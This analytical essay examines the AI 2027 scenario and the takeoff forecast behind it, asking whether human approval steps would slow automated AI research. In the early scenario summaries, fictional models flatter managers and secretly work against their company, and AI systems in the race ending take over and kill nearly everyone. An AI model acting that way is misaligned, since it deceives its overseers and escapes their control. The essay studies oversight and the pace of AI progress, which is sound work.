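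In AI 2027, each researcher at the fictional company OpenBrain comes to manage a team of AI agents. Agent-2, the company's model, is almost as good as the best people at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, so people still choose the research direction.

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model has dangerous abilities and partly because the company wants to focus on its own research. AI 2027 notes that a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release, partly because of safety testing. In the story, this delay does not slow OpenBrain's researchers, since they already have the model.

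In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by March 2027. Together they do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only 4 times faster than it would be without AI. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because research taste has proved hard to train.

In AI 2027, people need several days in April to check what Agent-3 does in one day. If they need three, a team that checked everything would have 60 days of checking left after a month. OpenBrain instead has Agent-2 do most of the supervising, and people read only a small part of the output. Anthropic solved its code review problem in much the same way in 2026. AI 2027 points out that the supervisor is now less intelligent than the model it supervises, a problem that also worries critics of AI reviewers.

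Outside testers have even less influence. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only deployment to outsiders. British officials therefore don't see the company's best models.

### Who approves what from June 2027

By June the multiplier is 10, and most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. The best researchers give high-level feedback, which the agents don't have to wait for, but spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the agents have found. According to the scenario, research would slow by 50% without these few people. The multiplier would then fall from 10 to 5.

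Agent-3 also begins to suggest how OpenBrain should divide its resources. Managers are skeptical at first but defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. They find it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to measure, because it tends to flatter managers. OpenBrain trains its existing model almost continuously instead of starting giant new training runs, so executives no longer have to make one of their largest decisions.

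In July, OpenBrain gives a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to outside evaluators one week before releasing it. Their preliminary results suggest it is extremely dangerous, since someone who retrained it could get detailed instructions for a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on safeguards that work as long as the model stays on the company's servers. A week is well within the range of real testing periods since 2024.

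In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September and raises the multiplier on the speed of AI research to about 50. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of its code and report anything suspicious to people. These copies find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and the safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using it until they can run more tests. Research that depends on Agent-4 would have to wait for those tests, and OpenBrain could lose its lead because DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

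In AI 2027, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials after a leak to the press in October. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 internally. The story splits into two endings at this decision, with a 6–4 vote in each.

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue. About ten human safety researchers keep looking for problems with Agent-3's help, but the story describes them as "bottlenecked on human judgment" because they can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Research on capabilities goes ahead without relying on human judgment. In November, after some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but this is a formality because the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Two years later, the AI systems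 kill nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people regain some control. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, shuts Agent-4 down once the researchers have proof that it was lying, and builds a model whose written reasoning people can follow. This model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Any change to the document that sets out how the models should behave now needs approval from the full committee of 10 to 20 members, including the President. People also read experiment reports and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

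AI 2027 doesn't explain how these readers keep up. By February 2028 the multiplier is 200, so each week brings almost four years of ordinary progress. In April the human researchers can no longer follow the work, and AI systems have written most of the safety case for the next model. Some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The most careful human review in the story therefore delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028.

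### How the forecast turns decades into months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where the multipliers come from. They define four milestones and estimate how long people alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from each one to the next. They then divide each estimate by the multiplier, which rises along the way.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people alone | Time with AI help |
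|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the 95-year step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

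A short formula shows how 19 years becomes a few months. If the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work progresses, then H years of human work take:

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The result is 0.30 years with H = 19, a = 25 and b = 250, and 0.16 years with H = 95, a = 250 and b = 2,000. Both match the simulation. The forecast therefore depends on multipliers in the hundreds, and a cap on them would lengthen the later steps most.

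### From 100 times faster coding to 5 times faster research

A superhuman coder speeds up coding by about 100 times, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, but research by only 5. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, analyze the results and discuss what to try next. If the mix of work stayed fixed, Amdahl's law would give a fivefold speedup only if coding had taken up 81% of the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't assume this. They expect the company to reorganize its research around cheap code, and estimate the gain from each change:

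- Concentrating chips on the most urgent project: 1.5 to 3 times
- Running smaller experiments: 1.2 to 2 times
- Wasting less computing power on bugs and hopeless runs: 1.2 to 2 times
- Designing more informative experiments: 1.1 to 1.5 times
- Losing the variety of human engineers: 0.8 to 1 times

Multiplying these gains gives about 5.8, which is rounded down to 5. The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on one team at a time. At present, a team that got all the chips would leave many of them idle while it wrote code. With instant code, it could start the next experiment almost as soon as the last one ended. But the company would have to move its chips between projects quickly. If managers needed a week to approve each move, much of this gain would disappear. Without any of this gain, the estimate falls from 5.8 to about 2.8.

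### Three estimates for fully automated research

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, when AI does all the research labor. Each copy works 30 times faster than the best human researcher, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier in three ways.

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized list of speedups | 417 | 130–1,900 |
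| Survey answers to separate questions | 26 | 8–139 |
| Survey answers to one overall question | 24 | 5–112 |

The itemized list starts from the coder's speedup of 5 and adds gains such as better research taste and earlier detection of failed experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the total "feels too high" and settle on 25. Some evidence supports their suspicion. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies had estimated how much faster AI would progress if 30 AI copies of every employee worked 30 times as fast. Their overall estimates averaged about 5, but their estimates of individual speedups multiplied to about 14. Itemized estimates seem to come out too high, perhaps because the gains overlap or the lists leave out things that slow research down.

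The estimate of 24 starts from the survey's overall answer of 5. That answer is doubled because the survey asked about all AI progress and the multiplier covers only software. The result is then multiplied by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the company's best researcher.

The estimate of 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but have no more chips, so they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. Based on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce a researcher's speed to 40%. They extend this to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, which gives a sevenfold speedup. (Their formula gives 26%, and a speedup of nearly eight.) They then multiply by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for the higher skill, and roughly halve the result because the copies would share blind spots.

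The close agreement between the estimates of 24 and 26 surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland and made them more confident. It should have made them only slightly more confident, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement is also weak evidence about human approvals, because the question was about a company where approvals are already automated. If every employee has 30 fast AI copies, the managers and reviewers have them too, and an approval that used to take two days takes less than two hours.

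### A two-day approval

None of the itemized tables has a line for approvals, safety review or human data, and the rest of the forecast doesn't count approvals or safety review as a delay. The forecast mentions human data once, in a reply to critics who cite Amdahl's law, and predicts that data written by AI will ease the shortage.

Suppose a research cycle takes 25 days, including two for an approval that only a person may give. AI speeds up the other 23 days by the multiplier, but the approval still takes two days.

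| Speed of everything else | Length of the cycle | Overall speedup | Extra progress per cycle needed to make up for the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6.6 days | 3.8× | 1.3× |
| 25× | 2.9 days | 8.6× | 2.9× |
| 250× | 2.1 days | 12.0× | 21× |
| 2,000× | 2.0 days | 12.4× | 161× |

The approval took up 8% of the original cycle. Once everything else runs 25 times faster, the approval takes up 68% of the new cycle and limits the overall speedup to 8.6 times. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 12.5 times. The step that would take people 19 years would therefore take more than a year and a half instead of 0.3 years, and the 95-year step would take more than seven and a half years instead of two months.

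Kokotajlo and Lifland answer part of this well by pointing out that progress depends on how much researchers learn from each cycle, as well as on how many cycles they complete. They give the example of an AI that can't speed up the coding of experiments but chooses much better ones, and so more than doubles the pace of progress even though coding takes half of researchers' time. Some of the 25-fold speedup comes from better choices, and an approval would not cancel that part. If better choices account for a factor of 2.5, the rest of the cycle runs 10 times faster, and the approval reduces the overall speedup from 25 to about 14.5.

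The reply is less convincing at higher multipliers. Reaching a multiplier of 2,000 despite the approval would require each cycle to produce 161 times as much progress as the example assumes. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible research taste is at least 1,000 times better than that of top humans. Their evidence is that human ability varies widely and shows no sign of reaching a limit. This makes some improvement beyond the human range likely but gives little indication of its size.

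The result also depends on how often people have to approve the work. If they approve only every tenth cycle, the speedup is about 22-fold, close to the full 25-fold. Reviewing each of the three AI systems in the forecast for a month before it starts work would add at most three months to a total of about nine. Frequent approvals of small steps would therefore slow a takeoff far more than occasional reviews of whole systems, even if each approval were quick.

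### How other scenarios remove people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He accepts that people would remain a serious bottleneck as long as AI could do only part of their job, and that the last tenth of the job might be especially hard to automate. He guesses that this would delay the process by a couple of years. His argument is about work that AI can't yet do, and he doesn't estimate the delay from human approvals that a company keeps by choice.

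Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI companies can automate AI research inside a data center before they collect the data to automate other jobs. The automated researchers would then invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, so collecting the data for other jobs would take only a few months. The paper is answering critics who say that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect.

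In this plan, most of the human data comes after the fastest part of the takeoff, so collecting it can't delay that part. The plan works only if AI can become superhuman at research without much human data about research, which is the kind of work where good tasks and reliable grades are hardest to get.

Tom Davidson of Forethought also disagrees with *AI 2027* about r, a number that determines whether automated research speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times the value of an AI system's research labor doubles when the cumulative effort put into AI software doubles. If r is above 1, each advance comes faster than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is about 4. They report that Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2, and that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected r to be near or below 1 after accounting for data and experiments. If r is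 1.2, small losses could stop the acceleration. A fixed human delay would set a minimum length for each cycle, whatever the value of r.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues by extrapolation that AI systems could come to build their successors. It reasons that since AI has acquired one research skill after another, it may acquire taste too.

All these works give some argument that AI will be able to do what researchers do, but much less explanation of why companies and governments would let it act without approval. *AI 2027* gives the fullest explanation, because it shows particular people giving up control and their reasons, but a believable story doesn't show that those decisions are likely.

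### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Soon after the scenario appeared, the blogger snewman published *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. In the post, snewman praised the scenario as the best-researched case for short timelines, but doubted that so many different activities could all speed up so much.

In the discussion that followed, snewman imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 190 of them but hardly helps with the other 10, those 10 still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can speed up by a factor of at most 100. The scenario's later multipliers, 250 and 2,000, are above that limit.

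One reply was that this misreads the milestone, because a superhuman AI researcher must by definition match the best people at every activity that could hold research up, while working 30 times faster. Even if AI is no better than a person at the last 10 activities, doing them 30 times faster raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. On this view, activities that are hard to automate would delay the superhuman researcher but couldn't slow it down much once it arrived.

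Snewman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, snewman admitted misunderstanding the term "superhuman AI researcher". Snewman still found the highest speedups hard to believe, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition. One of the scenario's writers, commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, maintained that "our analysis stands firm" and had taken the bottlenecks into account. The same writer admitted that the timelines might suffer from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take.

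The reply settles the matter only for activities that AI can do. If a law or company policy requires a person to do a step, such as signing off on an experiment, a superhuman researcher can't do it instead, even though it can judge the experiment as well as any manager. Snewman's critics agreed that outside constraints, such as a limited number of experiments, can still hold back a very fast AI. Compulsory human approval is another outside constraint, and the definition of the milestone doesn't remove it.

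Snewman also suspected that improving AI models involves many tasks far from a machine-learning researcher's expertise, such as judging business plans. A critic replied that expertise outside machine learning and software rarely matters for building more capable AI, except perhaps when collecting data from people, and that AI companies would eventually stop needing such data. Neither had a list of what people at AI companies do. Epoch AI made a start on this in 2026 by publishing a list of more than sixty research tasks.

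### Messy research and serial experiments

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the scenario for more practical reasons. In the newsletter's *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he describes AI research as a messy craft in which people poke around in the data, build intuitions and sometimes bet a large training run on a feeling. He thinks AI systems are heading toward rapid trial and error on narrow scores, which improves a model a little at a time but wouldn't lead anyone to try something like GPT-3.

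Lambert doubts that AI could monitor the "vibes" of a model, and gives GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example of how easily a company can lose them. He also thinks companies are unlikely to give automated researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because chips are scarce.

The second point has held up so far. People still set research priorities at OpenAI, and in its own ratings for August 2026, Anthropic found no research work that Claude did fully autonomously. But the scarcity of chips could also undermine Lambert's conclusion, because if an AI chose experiments better than people did, leaving the choice to people would waste expensive chips. Lambert's broader prediction, that AI would make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, has held up less well, since METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026.

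Lambert revised the argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He now accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Runaway self-improvement would require a closed loop in which each model brings a larger improvement than the last and friction doesn't grow. He expects friction to grow, because adding agents and chips also adds repetition and waste. Waiting for people would be one form of friction, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

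Human steps also matter less if, as Trammell argued in the post published by Epoch AI, extra chips can't shorten an experiment below some minimum. Suppose this minimum is three days in the 25-day cycle and all the labor takes no time. The cycle then takes five days with the two-day approval and three days without it. Removing the approval raises the speedup from 5 to 8.3, still far below a multiplier of 250.

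Kokotajlo and Lifland would answer that automated researchers can find ways to learn as much from smaller and shorter experiments. This is plausible for many questions about algorithms, but less so for how a method behaves in a very long training run, because the length is part of what the researchers want to test.

### Would competition remove the slow steps?

The strongest reason to expect companies to drop human approvals is that their rivals might do so first. This happens in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's leaders discuss the warnings about Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Because AI has made OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, the company would lose more than eight years of ordinary progress if it halted for two months.

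Smaller leads make the pressure worse. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario that builds on *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only one month behind. A one-month review would use up the company's whole lead. Lambert, who rejects the rest of the story, also thinks competition probably drove AI progress in 2025 more than technical skill did.

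In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has time for careful human review because the government reduces its competition. The President uses emergency powers to close the projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

Real companies have so far behaved less recklessly than OpenBrain. OpenAI and Anthropic held back important training for weeks in 2026, while close rivals kept working. The argument also assumes that human steps only cause delay. Anthropic, for example, froze its training environments for a month and found that many were faulty. A rival that skipped this check might have moved faster for a month and then trained on flawed tasks. Competition gives a company a reason to remove checks that take more time than they save, and to make the useful ones faster.

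Competition is most likely to remove the approvals that mainly protect people outside the company, unless a law or an agreement binds its rivals too. A company gains from a review that makes its model more reliable, but if the review slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would affect everyone, the company bears the whole delay and gets only a small part of the benefit.

Kokotajlo's team, which wrote *AI 2027*, proposes such an agreement in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and each checks that the other complies. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work to make it safe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says a similar plan aims to spread development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so," instead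 of one year.

*Plan A* describes what the team wants rather than what it expects. But its timeline differs from that of *AI 2027* by more than twelve years, mainly because of a political agreement. The team evidently believes that people could keep control of the pace for a long time if no competitor could take advantage of their caution.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In AI 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which suggests that actual progress is close to this schedule or slightly ahead of it. However, the two figures measure different things, since METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included the effect of more computing power.

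The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on November 10, five days after METR published its estimate. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the contributor with the earliest forecast gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

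The prediction about researchers is about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true even if people still approved every important experiment. The prediction about top experts depends more on what companies allow, because it leaves little time between the two milestones. Suppose AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in the middle of 2027. If people kept the two-day approval in every cycle, and each cycle brought no more progress than before, AI could make at most about six years of ordinary progress in the remaining six months. In the 2025 forecast, the next step in AI research ability alone would take people 19 years. An ordinary company rule that a person must approve each round of experiments could therefore delay the later milestone by a year or more, even without a treaty or pause.
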